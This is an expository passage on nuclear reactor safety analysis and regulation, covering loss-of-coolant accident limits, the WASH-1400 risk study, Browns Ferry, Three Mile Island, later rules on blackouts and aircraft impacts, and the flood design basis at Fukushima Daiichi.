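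In the first stage, called blowdown, the pressure collapses and the remaining water begins to flash into steam. The chain reaction stops even if the control rods do not move, because it needs liquid water to slow the neutrons. Flow through the core reverses and steam covers the fuel rods. The fuel pellets are much hotter than the cladding, so their stored heat flows outward and the cladding temperature rises sharply. Pumps in the unbroken loops may briefly push water back up and cool part of the core. Even where the rods stay dry, blowdown removes about half of the heat, according to Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia.

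Ten to fifteen seconds after the break, the pressure is low enough for the accumulators to open. These are tanks of cold water under gas pressure, and they need no pump or electricity. At first their water does little good, because steam rushing out of the vessel sweeps it into the broken pipe, an effect that surprised researchers in the Idaho tests of 1970. Appendix K requires analysts to assume that none of the emergency water injected during this period stays in the vessel.

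After 20 to 30 seconds, the pressure in the reactor has fallen nearly to that of the containment. Water can now run down the inside wall of the vessel, and it fills the space below the core within a few seconds. When it reaches the hot fuel, it boils violently. The steam must pass through a steam generator and a pump to reach the break, and its pressure holds back the water coming in from below. The upper parts of the fuel therefore keep heating up until the water in the core is several feet deep. The upper parts begin to cool after two to four minutes, and eventually water wets the whole core again.

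The peak temperature depends heavily on the method. Analysts for Wolf Creek, a plant in Kansas, tried three assumptions about how fast water would leave the broken pipe. The slowest discharge gave the highest peak, 2,100°F, which was 100°F below the licensing limit. A realistic simulation of a complete cold-leg break in a typical US plant gave about 1,250°F. The two calculations used different plants and computer programs, so the 850°F gap only roughly indicates how much the older rules raise the calculated temperature. Experiments suggest that the rules do account for much of the gap. In the long-delayed reactor tests in Idaho, the cladding stayed well below the licensing limit, and researchers saw the fuel cool rapidly during blowdown. Appendix K calculations include little of this cooling, because analysts may not assume that a rod that has dried out returns to efficient boiling before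 blowdown ends.

Oxidation depends on time as well as temperature. Under the formula that Appendix K prescribes, cladding 0.57 millimeters thick would need about eleven minutes at a steady 2,200°F to oxidize through 17% of its thickness from the outside. It would need less than three minutes if the cladding had burst and steam was reacting with both surfaces. A core that begins to cool within two to four minutes can meet the limit, but a long delay in reflooding could push oxidation past the limit even if the temperature never exceeded 2,200°F.

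For the fourth limit, analysts calculate how far the cladding swells and whether it blocks the channels between the rods. The fifth limit requires the emergency pumps, their power supply and the heat exchangers to keep working long after the first few minutes, because decay heat declines slowly. The pumps draw from a large tank at first, and when it runs low they must recirculate the water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment.

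Because the computer model may contain errors, a plant's owner must report errors and changes to the NRC at least once a year, even after the plant has passed the analysis. If they alter the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F in total, counting increases and decreases alike, the owner must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. At a plant with a margin of 100°F, two errors of just over 50°F each could use up the whole margin.

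### From a few accidents to a safe plant

A plant that passes these calculations has shown that it can cope with the cases analyzed. Regulators also rely on it to cope with many that nobody calculated, and the reasoning behind this has four premises:

1. The listed accidents place the greatest demand on each safety function.
2. Equipment that copes with these accidents will also cope with lesser ones.
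3. Failures are independent enough that it is sufficient to plan for any one of them.
4. Pessimistic assumptions compensate for whatever the analysts left out.

Each premise holds in many cases, and each has exceptions.

The listed accidents are the most demanding only among those that regulators agreed to consider. Regulators left a burst reactor vessel off the list, and by 1974 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had better grounds for leaving it out. According to the NRC course, the committee estimated the probability at less than one in a million per vessel per year and concluded that existing safety systems could handle the most likely kinds of vessel failure. These findings concern likelihood and do not show that a pipe break is worse than a burst vessel.

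A plant could lose its normal water supply, which is an anticipated occurrence, and a common-cause failure could then keep the control rods from entering the core. The NRC manual puts this event beyond the design basis because it requires the complete failure of a protection system that already meets the single-failure criterion. Because of this exclusion, the event needed a separate rule.

A plant that can survive the largest pipe break will not necessarily survive every smaller one. A small break leaves the reactor at high pressure, and low-pressure pumps cannot force water in, however large they are. In a simulation of a 3-inch break by Shockling and colleagues, the accumulators opened after about 2,200 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds in the largest break.

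Severity does not increase steadily with break size. In calculations that Todreas presents for another case, a 2-inch break gave a peak temperature of 1,276°F, a 3-inch break 1,829°F and a 4-inch break 1,531°F, all well within the limit. The 2-inch break loses water slowly, so the high-pressure pumps can nearly keep up. The 4-inch break loses water faster but also lowers the pressure sooner, so the accumulators open after about ten minutes instead of about twenty. The 3-inch break combines a substantial loss of water with a long wait for the accumulators to open. Section 50.46 largely deals with this problem by requiring calculations for a range of break sizes.

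The calculations represent control room operators less well. A large break is mostly over before the operators need to act, but a small one may last for an hour, and its outcome depends partly on whether they understand it. The list includes a single operator error as an initiating event, but it is harder to represent a crew that mistakes a small leak for an excess of water and turns down every emergency pump. The AEC's task force on emergency cooling pointed out in 1967 that small breaks might matter for safety, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island confirmed it.

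A single misreading can disable all the pumps at once, even though each pump works. Identical pumps can also share a manufacturing defect, or the same technician may set both trains wrongly. The single-failure criterion formally covers some of these cases, because the AEC's 1967 wording counts several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. But analysts can apply this only to causes they have thought of.

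When the AEC published its general design criteria in 1971, it listed common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several components, among the matters for which it had yet to develop criteria. According to the NRC course, this gap remained in 2002. The 1967 draft had called for at least two emergency cooling systems, preferably of different designs, but the 1971 criteria allowed a single system with duplicate parts. Duplicate parts protect well against the chance failure of one pump, but much less against a flaw that both pumps share.

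Sometimes the accident itself is the common cause of failure in both trains. Water bursting from a broken pipe can strip insulation from nearby equipment, and the debris can wash down to the sump and collect on the screen in front of the emergency pumps. If the screens for both trains are blocked, the second train does not help. The NRC opened Generic Safety Issue 191 to study this possibility in pressurized water reactors. The plants' calculations had assumed that the pumps would provide long-term cooling, and the study examined whether water could reach them.

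Nourbakhsh, who advises the NRC's reactor safeguards committee, writes that design-basis accidents are predefined and limited to single failures in active safety systems, while probabilistic risk assessments also cover combinations of failures.

**Pessimistic assumptions.** Adding 20% to the decay heat provides a margin if a pump delivers slightly less water than expected or a model is slightly inaccurate, but it gives little protection if no water arrives. About a minute after shutdown, a typical fuel rod without any cooling would heat up by roughly 4°F per second. At that rate, it would go from the realistic peak of 1,250°F to the limit of 2,200°F in about four minutes.

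An assumption that is pessimistic for one question may be optimistic for another, so analysts must choose assumptions to suit the harm they are studying. They should assume high pressure inside the containment when testing its strength, but low pressure when testing core cooling, because low pressure makes it harder for steam to leave the reactor and for water to enter. Appendix K therefore requires them to assume that all the systems that reduce containment pressure are working.

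The limits can also become outdated. In 2014 the NRC proposed replacing them (*Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*) because research had found new ways that cladding becomes brittle during a loss of coolant, but the existing limits were still in force in July 2026. The industry also wants to leave fuel in reactors for longer, and such fuel may break into fragments and spill out if its cladding bursts. A petition to the NRC argued that the temperature and oxidation limits do not ensure a coolable core in these conditions. It proposed replacing them with a limit on burst rods, 1% for small breaks and 10% for large ones, which it said Germany already applied. The NRC's 2026 proposal includes requirements on fragmentation. The dispute is over whether temperature is still the right thing to measure, so a more pessimistic temperature calculation would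 not settle it.

### What a fixed list does well

Despite these exceptions, the list's main advantage is that outsiders can check the work. A reviewer can check whether the applicant assumed 102% power, found the worst single failure and kept the peak cladding temperature below 2,200°F, and can repeat the calculation with another program. A judgment that a plant is "safe enough" gives the reviewer far less to verify. When an applicant fails, the reviewer and the applicant can also see by how much and which assumption is responsible.

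The list of design-basis accidents lets designers work out the size of a tank, the flow of a pump and the starting time of a diesel before anyone orders the equipment. They also know that a design meeting the limits is likely to pass that part of the review. Nobody has to agree on how often the largest pipe will break, which the AEC could not have established in the 1960s. Nourbakhsh judges that this approach has prevented undue risk to the public, but recommends that regulators use probabilistic studies to find events that the designers did not foresee.

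The resulting equipment also has more capacity than many other accidents require. An hour after shutdown, a 3,000-megawatt core boils away about 15 kilograms of water a second. A low-pressure pump sized to refill the vessel after the largest break can typically deliver more than ten times as much. The pump can therefore cool the core after many events that nobody analyzed, provided it has electricity and water and the reactor pressure is low enough.

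## Accidents and studies that exposed gaps before 2011

In the early 1970s nobody knew how often an accident would leave a reactor's emergency pumps without electricity or water, or with too much pressure to pump against. The AEC set up a team in 1972 to find out, and after the agency was broken up, the NRC published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million.

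According to Wellock, AEC leaders hoped the study would replace the alarming figures in WASH-740 with reassuring ones. They approved the full project in May 1973 after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million, although he had not yet done much of the detailed work.

### Event trees and fault trees

The team examined two plants, a pressurized water reactor and a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel. They combined two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with something going wrong, such as a small pipe break, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works or fails. Every path ends with a cooled core or a melted one, and analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to find how often it occurs.

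A fault tree supplies the probabilities at the branches of an event tree. It starts with the failure of a whole system and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Complete safety systems fail too rarely to leave a useful record, but pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be estimated.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method can reveal which failures matter most. Suppose emergency injection fails if both its pumps fail, or if a technician has left closed the one valve that supplies them with water. Each pump fails once in 50 attempts, so both fail once in 2,500. The valve is closed once in 1,000. The system then fails about once in 700 attempts. If small breaks occur once in 1,000 reactor-years, this sequence melts a core about once in 700,000 reactor-years. A third pump would reduce the system's failure rate only to about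 once in 1,000 attempts, because the valve causes most of the failures.

Rasmussen's team similarly found that human error, testing and maintenance were important contributors to failure in about half of the safety systems in real plants. The team also found that many accident sequences that seemed to require several separate failures needed only one, because losing one system disabled others that depended on it.

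### The large break moves down the ranking

The NRC study put the frequency of core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. Experts had often quoted a figure of one in a million. With the 100 reactors then expected by 1980, the central estimate implied one meltdown every 200 years.

Large pipe breaks accounted for only about a tenth of the total core-melt frequency. In the pressurized water reactor, small breaks were important contributors, and so were transients such as a loss of outside power followed by failure to remove decay heat. In the boiling water reactor, the main contributors were failure to stop the chain reaction and failure to remove decay heat after a transient. Licensing had ranked accidents by the demand they placed on equipment, but ranking them by how often they would melt the core produced a very different order, because small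 breaks and transients happen more often and depend more on what the operators do.

The team's estimates supported some of the old exclusions. The team estimated that a reactor vessel would burst once in ten million years, a rate that would have to be about a hundred times higher to affect the total. They also concluded that most meltdowns would do less harm than people had assumed. The most likely kind would cause less than one early death. The worst case they calculated, expected once in a billion reactor-years, would cause 3,300.

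The study was weaker on external hazards. It judged that earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and tidal waves were unlikely to change the total, largely because plants were already designed against them. This reasoning assumes that the design values were high enough and that plants were built to them, but the team's check found that some of the earthquake design fell short of the requirements. The team also acknowledged that it could not prove it had included every important accident sequence, though it thought it was unlikely to have missed one large enough to matter.

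### The Lewis review

The executive summary of WASH-1400 compared reactors with more familiar dangers and concluded that 100 plants were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as meteorites were. Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016) recounts that Representative Morris Udall complained to the NRC in 1977 that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. The agency appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

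Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the error bounds "greatly understated". They blamed scarce data, poor statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low, because weak treatment of common-cause failures probably lowered it, while cautious assumptions and the omission of operators' ability to improvise raised it. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study had concluded.

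Defenders of the study agreed that it understated the uncertainty but thought its central estimate was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the consulting firm Science Applications, calculated that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13 and that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. The firm was not a disinterested judge, because it had helped to quantify the event and fault trees in the original study.

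Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely and more quickly, especially to rank safety problems. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. The group also criticized the agency for neglecting the study's most useful result by still giving small breaks, transients and human error too little attention in its research and regulation.

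In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk estimates. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

Two accidents tested the bounding argument. On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks where cables passed through a wall. One held up a candle to check for a draft, and the flame ignited the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and, according to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, damaged hundreds of safety-related cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems. The operators lowered the reactor pressure and used pumps that were not part of those systems to keep the core covered with water.

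The fire at Browns Ferry disproved the assumption that safety systems fail independently. The plant had duplicate pumps and power supplies, but the cables for both sets ran close enough together for one fire to reach them. Rasmussen's team, whose study was nearly finished, estimated that a fire of this kind would melt a core about once in 100,000 reactor-years, or about 20% of their estimated core-melt frequency from all causes. In 1980 the NRC required plants to use barriers or distance to keep one set of shutdown equipment safe from any single fire.

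The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, began early on March 28, 1979, with an anticipated occurrence: the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. Pressure rose in the reactor and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open, leaving the reactor with a small leak. A control room light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it was closed.

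The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and could have kept the core covered. But the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls reactor pressure, and this made the water level in the tank rise. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the system, so within minutes they sharply cut the emergency flow. The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

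Equipment able to cope with the largest break was expected to cope with smaller ones too, and at Three Mile Island it would have done so if the operators had left it running. Analysts of a large break assume that operators take no corrective action in the first ten minutes. This was considered pessimistic because action was expected only to help, but the operators at Three Mile Island acted in under five minutes and made the accident much worse. A relief valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Operators there had also cut the emergency flow, but the reactor was at low power and they found the leak in about 20 minutes.

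The accident also bears on the dispute over the study's estimates. US commercial plants of these types had accumulated perhaps 400 reactor-years by March 1979. At the estimated rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2%. At the study's upper bound, it was about 11%. If the estimate had been 12 times too high, the chance would have been below 0.2%. One accident cannot establish how often meltdowns happen, but this one is hard to reconcile with the view that the study greatly overestimated the risk.

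### No general rule for melted cores

In October 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC asked for comment on whether to require that reactor designs cope with damaged or melted cores. Such a rule would have ended the practice of treating these accidents as too unlikely to design for. The NRC abandoned the idea in August 1985, when it concluded in a policy statement on severe accidents that existing plants posed no undue risk and that it had no basis for immediate action on a general rule.

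The policy called for new designs to undergo a probabilistic risk assessment, comply with the requirements adopted since Three Mile Island, and resolve the outstanding safety issues. It also called for a systematic search of each existing plant for weaknesses specific to it. In 1988, the NRC asked owners to begin these searches. Owners might voluntarily fix the weaknesses they found, but the NRC could not always require them to.

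The obstacle was the backfit rule, section 50.109, which governs new requirements for plants already licensed. Owners had long complained about such changes. According to the NRC history, by 1976 regulators had required 22 upgrades at the small Humboldt Bay plant in California for safety issues common to several plants, and had raised another 42 issues specific to its design. The agency tightened the rule in 1985. In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court struck down that version because it could have allowed cost to influence decisions about adequate protection.

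Under the 1988 version of the backfit rule, the NRC can impose a change without weighing its cost against its benefit if a plant needs the change to provide adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements. Any other change must substantially increase safety, and the increase must justify the cost.

This test depends heavily on estimated frequencies. For many years the NRC valued each person-rem avoided (one rem of radiation received by one person) at $1,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that a modification would prevent one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years at a plant with 30 years left to run, and that each meltdown would give the surrounding population a total of one million person-rem. The modification would avoid an expected 300 person-rem, worth $300,000, so it would fail the test if it cost $2 million. If the meltdown were really ten times more likely, the benefit would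 be $3 million and the modification would pass. The Lewis group's finding about error bounds therefore mattered for regulation, because a tenfold error in an estimated frequency could determine whether the NRC could require a change.

### Hydrogen, failed shutdown and blackout

Without a general rule, the NRC dealt with hazards beyond the design basis one at a time, starting with hydrogen. At Three Mile Island, far more of the cladding reacted with steam than the 1% allowed for a design-basis loss of coolant, and the resulting hydrogen burned inside the containment about ten hours into the accident. That containment was large and strong, but many others were smaller because they relied on pools of water or baskets of ice to condense steam, and a similar burn could have broken them.

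In 1981 the NRC required owners of reactors with the smallest type of containment to fill it with nitrogen during operation, so that hydrogen could not burn. In 1985 it required two medium-sized types to withstand the hydrogen produced if 75% of the cladding around the fuel reacted. Most owners installed igniters to burn the gas in small amounts before it could build up. The requirement was less strict than those for design-basis accidents. Owners could use more realistic estimates of the containment's strength, and they had to show that essential equipment would survive a burn but did not have to qualify it to the full safety-related standard. The igniters needed alternating current, so they would not work in a blackout. The NRC had addressed hydrogen and blackouts in separate rules, and it later had to study the combination as a separate safety issue.

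The dispute over reactors that fail to shut down began earlier, which Wellock traces to 1969. That year E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisory committee, noted that each plant had about one transient a year that required shutdown. He estimated that the control rods would fail to respond about once in a thousand demands, so with 1,000 reactors, one would fail to shut down every year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, called this "nonsense", and other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The estimates differed largely over common causes of failure, such as a manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

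In response, the AEC's staff set an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years, and no more than one in ten million from any single scenario. Nobody could verify such a number without generations of operating experience. The argument was still unresolved in February 1983, when both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically twice in four days. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. Poor maintenance had affected both breakers, so the second breaker, which was supposed to make failure incredible, had given little protection.

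In 1984, the NRC issued a rule requiring pressurized water reactors to have separate equipment to stop the turbine and start the backup water supply to the steam generators if the normal shutdown signal failed. Some designs also needed a second system for inserting the control rods. Boiling water reactors needed another way to insert the rods, an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a larger supply of boron solution, which absorbs neutrons. The new equipment had to be reliable and independent of the existing shutdown system, but it did not have to be safety-related or meet the single-failure criterion.

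The NRC took even longer to write a rule on station blackout. Bartel observes that WASH-1400 had identified it as an important sequence in 1975, but the NRC did not issue its rule until 1988. It acted because evidence had accumulated about how often plants lost outside power and how often emergency diesels failed to start. Duplicate diesels met the single-failure criterion, but the estimated frequency of losing all of them was too high to ignore.

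Each plant's owner had to show that the plant could keep the core cooled for a set period without normal or emergency alternating current, and then recover. The period was four or eight hours for most plants, depending on the reliability of the diesel generators and the likely frequency and length of outside power losses. Owners could rely on batteries and steam-driven pumps, or add another power source. They did not have to assume a further independent failure or a pipe break at the same time, and equipment added for the purpose did not have to be safety-related. The rule was also based on the assumption that someone would restore power within hours.

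### After September 2001

WASH-1400 used the known rate of large aircraft crashes to estimate that one would strike a plant and melt fuel between once in 100 million and once in a billion reactor-years. This estimate covered only accidental crashes. After hijackers flew airliners into buildings on September 11, 2001, the historical crash rate could not be used to predict whether someone would deliberately target a reactor. WASH-1400 had not estimated the probability of sabotage because it found no convincing way to do so.

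In February 2002 the NRC ordered owners to prepare for the loss of large areas of a plant to explosions or fire. They had to develop ways to maintain or restore core cooling, containment and used fuel cooling with readily available resources. The agency made this a regulation in 2009 and moved it in 2019 to the section on mitigating beyond-design-basis events. Owners could plan to use portable pumps and improvised connections instead of permanent safety-related systems. They also did not have to prove by calculation that the core would survive a particular pattern of damage. The NRC still considered the requirement necessary for adequate protection and therefore did not have to subject it to a cost test.

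A second 2009 rule, section 50.150, covered the design of new reactors. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025), an applicant must show that if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant, either the core would still be cooled or the containment would remain intact. The design must also protect used fuel, and it must meet these requirements with less reliance than usual on operator action.

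The requirements were again less strict than those for a design-basis accident. Applicants could use realistic calculations instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. They had to describe the protective features in the safety analysis report but not submit the assessment itself. The NRC classified the rule as an enhancement beyond adequate protection, which later made it easier to remove.

### An expiry date for the aircraft rule

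Regulators can also remove hazards from the set that designers must address. In 2003 the NRC stopped requiring equipment to control the modest amount of hydrogen expected from a design-basis loss of coolant, after studies showed that this amount posed little threat to the containment. It kept the protections against the much larger amounts from a severe accident. The case for dropping the aircraft rule is more contested.

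An executive order of April 2025 directed the NRC to attach expiry dates to certain regulations. The agency proposed one for the aircraft rule (section 50.150) that December, withdrew it in January 2026 after critical comments, then adopted it in April. Under the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the aircraft rule will lapse on April 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it, which it can do for up to five years at a time. Before then, the public must have a chance to comment on the rule's costs and benefits.

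The NRC argues that the assumptions behind its 2009 cost estimate for aircraft impact assessments no longer hold. It had expected hardly any new applications for construction permits or operating licenses for 20 years, but has since received several. It had also expected the new reactors to be large and water-cooled, with thick containments that already gave considerable protection, so most of the cost would come from the assessment itself. Some newer designs may not need such a containment for other accidents, and strengthening them against aircraft would cost much more. Locked cockpits and tighter airport security have also made an attack less likely. The agency expects that the safety benefit would no longer justify the cost.

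Better aviation security lowers the benefit of the rule, but the rest of this argument does not clearly favor repeal. More applications mean more reactors to protect as well as more assessments to pay for, and strengthening a building helps more when it offers less resistance to an aircraft. The NRC replies that the newer designs partly make up for their weaker resistance because they are smaller and release less energy in an accident. It did not quantify the benefit in 2009 and has not yet done so for the repeal.

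Six submissions raised objections that the NRC considered significant. They came from three private citizens, state agencies in Nevada and New York, and the Institute for Policy Integrity, an academic group. Several commenters pointed out that the fire and explosion requirements cover the response after an aircraft impact, whereas the aircraft rule requires designers to consider an impact before construction. The NRC acknowledged that the two have "slightly different objectives" but maintained that only the fire and explosion requirements are necessary for adequate protection. Applicants must still assess accidental crashes when they choose a site.

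Other commenters objected that the NRC could not end the rule without a formal cost-benefit analysis. The agency agreed and promised a full one before deciding whether to end the rule. It also agreed with a commenter's warning that some owners could later alter features built to resist aircraft, although they would first have to evaluate the safety effects under the ordinary rules for plant changes.

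The NRC has already left the requirement out of its new Part 53 licensing rules. Its July 2026 proposal to stop requiring analysis of control rod ejection would go further, because that accident is part of the design basis.

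## Design-basis floods and earthquakes, and what happened at Fukushima

Analysts can define the largest pipe break exactly, because the worst case is a complete break. Floods and earthquakes have no such obvious upper limit, so someone has to choose a water height or ground acceleration, and engineers design the plant to withstand anything up to that value. The plant's safety then depends on how well the value was chosen and on what happens when a flood or earthquake exceeds it.

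### The worst on record, or a chosen frequency

The older method relies on historical records. General Design Criterion 2, one of the criteria the AEC issued in 1971, requires designers to consider the most severe natural events reported for the site and its surroundings, and to add enough margin to allow for records that are inaccurate, sparse and short. It does not specify how much margin is enough. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers in the 1960s and 1970s usually took the strongest earthquake in the regional record, increased its strength, and assumed that it would strike at the closest point to the site.

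Short records are a serious weakness in estimating design-basis floods. If a flood of a certain height occurs on average once in 1,000 years, the chance that designers will find no such flood in 400 years of good records is 0.999^400, or about 67%.

The newer method uses a hazard curve, which gives the estimated yearly frequency of shaking or flooding above each level at a site. For shaking, analysts list the earthquake sources that could affect the site and estimate how often each produces earthquakes of a given size. They then estimate how likely the shaking from each earthquake is to exceed a given level at the plant, and add up the results. The designer reads off the level for a chosen frequency.

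Estimates of how often a tsunami will exceed a given height depend heavily on which earthquake sources the analysts include. In an example with invented numbers, magnitude 8 earthquakes strike off a coast once a century. One in ten sends a wave higher than 6 meters to the plant, and one in 500 sends a wave higher than 10 meters. Magnitude 9 earthquakes strike once in 1,000 years. Half of them send a wave higher than 6 meters, and three in ten send one higher than 10 meters. Together, the two sources produce waves above 6 meters about once in 670 years and above 10 meters about once in 3,100 years. If the analysts leave out magnitude 9 because nobody has recorded one there, the estimates become once in 1,000 years and once in 50,000. The omission understates the frequency by a factor of 1.5 at 6 meters and 16 at 10 meters.

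Frequencies of this kind sound more reassuring than they are. The chance that a once-in-1,000-years level is exceeded at least once in 40 years, the original term of a US operating license, is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^40 ≈ 3.9%

A level exceeded on average once in 10,000 years has a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in 40 years. Japan had 17 nuclear power sites in 2011. If the owners had designed every site for a once-in-1,000-years flood, and floods at different sites were independent, the chance of a flood exceeding the design value at one or more sites in 40 years would be about 49%.

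The designer also needs to know how quickly the hazard grows beyond the chosen point. The NRC's 2007 guide on earthquakes starts with the shaking exceeded once in 10,000 years and multiplies it by 0.6 × A^0.8, or by 1 if that is larger, where A is the ratio of the 100,000-year shaking to the 10,000-year shaking. The design value is 4% above the 10,000-year shaking if the rarer shaking is twice as strong, and 44% above it if the rarer shaking is three times as strong.

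### Cliff-edge effects

A cliff-edge effect is a large jump in damage caused by a small increase in a hazard. Flooding is prone to such effects because water damages only the equipment it reaches. If a plant's buildings stand 10 meters above sea level, a 9.5-meter wave may wreck the pumps on the shore but leave the buildings dry. An 11-meter wave can pour through the doors into the basements, where it may reach every generator and electrical panel at once.

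Earthquake damage usually increases more gradually than flood damage. Engineers use pessimistic estimates of the strength of steel and concrete, and a pipe that bends slightly can still carry water, so a plant shaken somewhat harder than its design value has a good chance of surviving. But with a cliff edge, a core melt may be nearly as frequent as an event that exceeds the design value.

Fukushima Daiichi experienced an earthquake and a tsunami on the same afternoon. In the Unit 2 reactor building, peak horizontal acceleration reached 550 gal, compared with 438 gal in the latest reassessment before the accident. (A gal is one centimeter per second squared, and gravity is about 981 gal.) The tsunami damage is undisputed, but investigators differed on whether the earthquake also damaged the plant's safety equipment. The IAEA found no indication that the shaking had caused notable damage to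 it. A commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, thought in 2012 that a small leak might have opened at Unit 1. Japan's new regulator examined that possibility in 2014 and rejected it.

### From 3.1 meters to 6.1

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s on a coastal bluff about 35 meters high. It excavated the site so that Units 1 to 4 stood about 10 meters above the sea and the seawater pumps about 4 meters. The designers set the design-basis tsunami at 3.1 meters. This was the highest water level observed at the nearby port of Onahama, and it followed the 1960 Chilean earthquake.

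TEPCO increased its tsunami estimate twice. Using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002, it obtained a height of 5.7 meters, according to slides by the nuclear engineer Omoto (2016), *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*. In 2009 it used newer data on tides and the sea floor and obtained 6.1 meters. By all these estimates, the main buildings would stay dry. The company raised the motors of the pumps that remove decay heat, but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators.

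### The wave and the loss of power

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for refueling and maintenance. The shaking damaged power lines and switching equipment, and the plant lost all outside power. Emergency diesel generators started at all six units. The IAEA concludes that the plant had responded as its designers intended up to this point.

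The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and seawalls designed for 5.5 meters held it back. Roughly ten minutes later, a wave that ran up to a height of 14 or 15 meters overwhelmed them. It destroyed the seawater pumps on the shore, so the diesel generators that depended on seawater for cooling could not keep running. Water then entered the turbine and reactor buildings and damaged electrical equipment on the lower floors.

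Three of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators were air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps. The water did not reach the air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4, but it flooded the basement that held their switchgear, the panels that connect a generator to the equipment it powers. Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6, which stood on higher ground, continued to supply power. Duplicate generators of two types had satisfied the single-failure criterion, but one flood disabled nearly all of them or their switchgear.

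Units 1 to 5 were in station blackout. Their batteries should have powered instruments and control valves for about eight hours. At Units 1, 2 and 4, however, water reached the batteries or their connections, and DC power failed within 10 to 15 minutes. Operators could no longer read the water level or pressure in the reactors, and they had no procedure for losing AC and DC power together.

Unit 1 was the first reactor to melt down. It had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps by running its steam through tubes in a tank of cold water. Operators had been turning the condenser on and off, as their procedures required, to avoid cooling the vessel too fast, and it was off when the wave struck. At 6:18 p.m. some indicator lamps came back on and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them, but the condenser still did not work. Other valves inside the containment,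 which were designed to close when control power failed, had apparently closed as well.

Workers planned to inject water with fire engines and a diesel fire pump. These could inject water only if the reactor pressure was below about 8 bar, but a reading at 8:07 p.m. showed about 70 bar. Small pipe breaks also leave the pressure too high for low-pressure pumps.

At Unit 3 the batteries survived, and steam-driven pumps kept the core covered until early on March 13. Unit 2's steam-driven pump, designed to run for at least four hours, ran for almost three days without control power before it failed on March 14. At both units, the crews could not lower the pressure and inject water from another source in time, and the cores melted. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but hydrogen had reached it from Unit 3 through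 shared ducts. The containments around all three melted cores eventually failed, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 kilometers.

Units 5 and 6 survived because Unit 6 had the one working generator. Workers could also use it to power Unit 5 because TEPCO had installed cables between neighboring pairs of reactors years earlier. No cable connected it to Units 1 to 4, and Units 3 and 4 remained without power for more than 14 days.

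### Why the design height was too low

TEPCO and its regulators set the design-basis tsunami too low, did not act when they later received evidence that it was too low, and had no adequate plan for a wave higher than expected. Each of these failures contributed to the disaster, and each calls for a different remedy.

The low design height came partly from a lack of data. The IAEA notes that there were no historical records of tsunami levels at the site and no evidence of past earthquakes directly offshore. The designers took this absence as support for 3.1 meters, although 400 years without a recorded event is weak evidence about something that happens once in 1,000 years. The earthquake study for Units 1 and 2 also relied mainly on regional records, without the safeguard, common elsewhere, of increasing the recorded maximum or assuming it occurred closer to the plant.

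Earthquakes in other countries suggested that the Japan Trench, off Fukushima, could produce a larger earthquake than TEPCO assumed. The Chilean earthquake had a magnitude of 9.5, and one in Alaska in 1964 had a magnitude of 9.2. Both occurred where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, as at the Japan Trench. TEPCO used the Chilean earthquake as a distant source of waves, but did not consider what an earthquake of that size would do off Japan. Most Japanese seismologists at the time shared the company's view that the trench could produce only about magnitude 8, but it was a mistake to leave so little margin in case that view was wrong.

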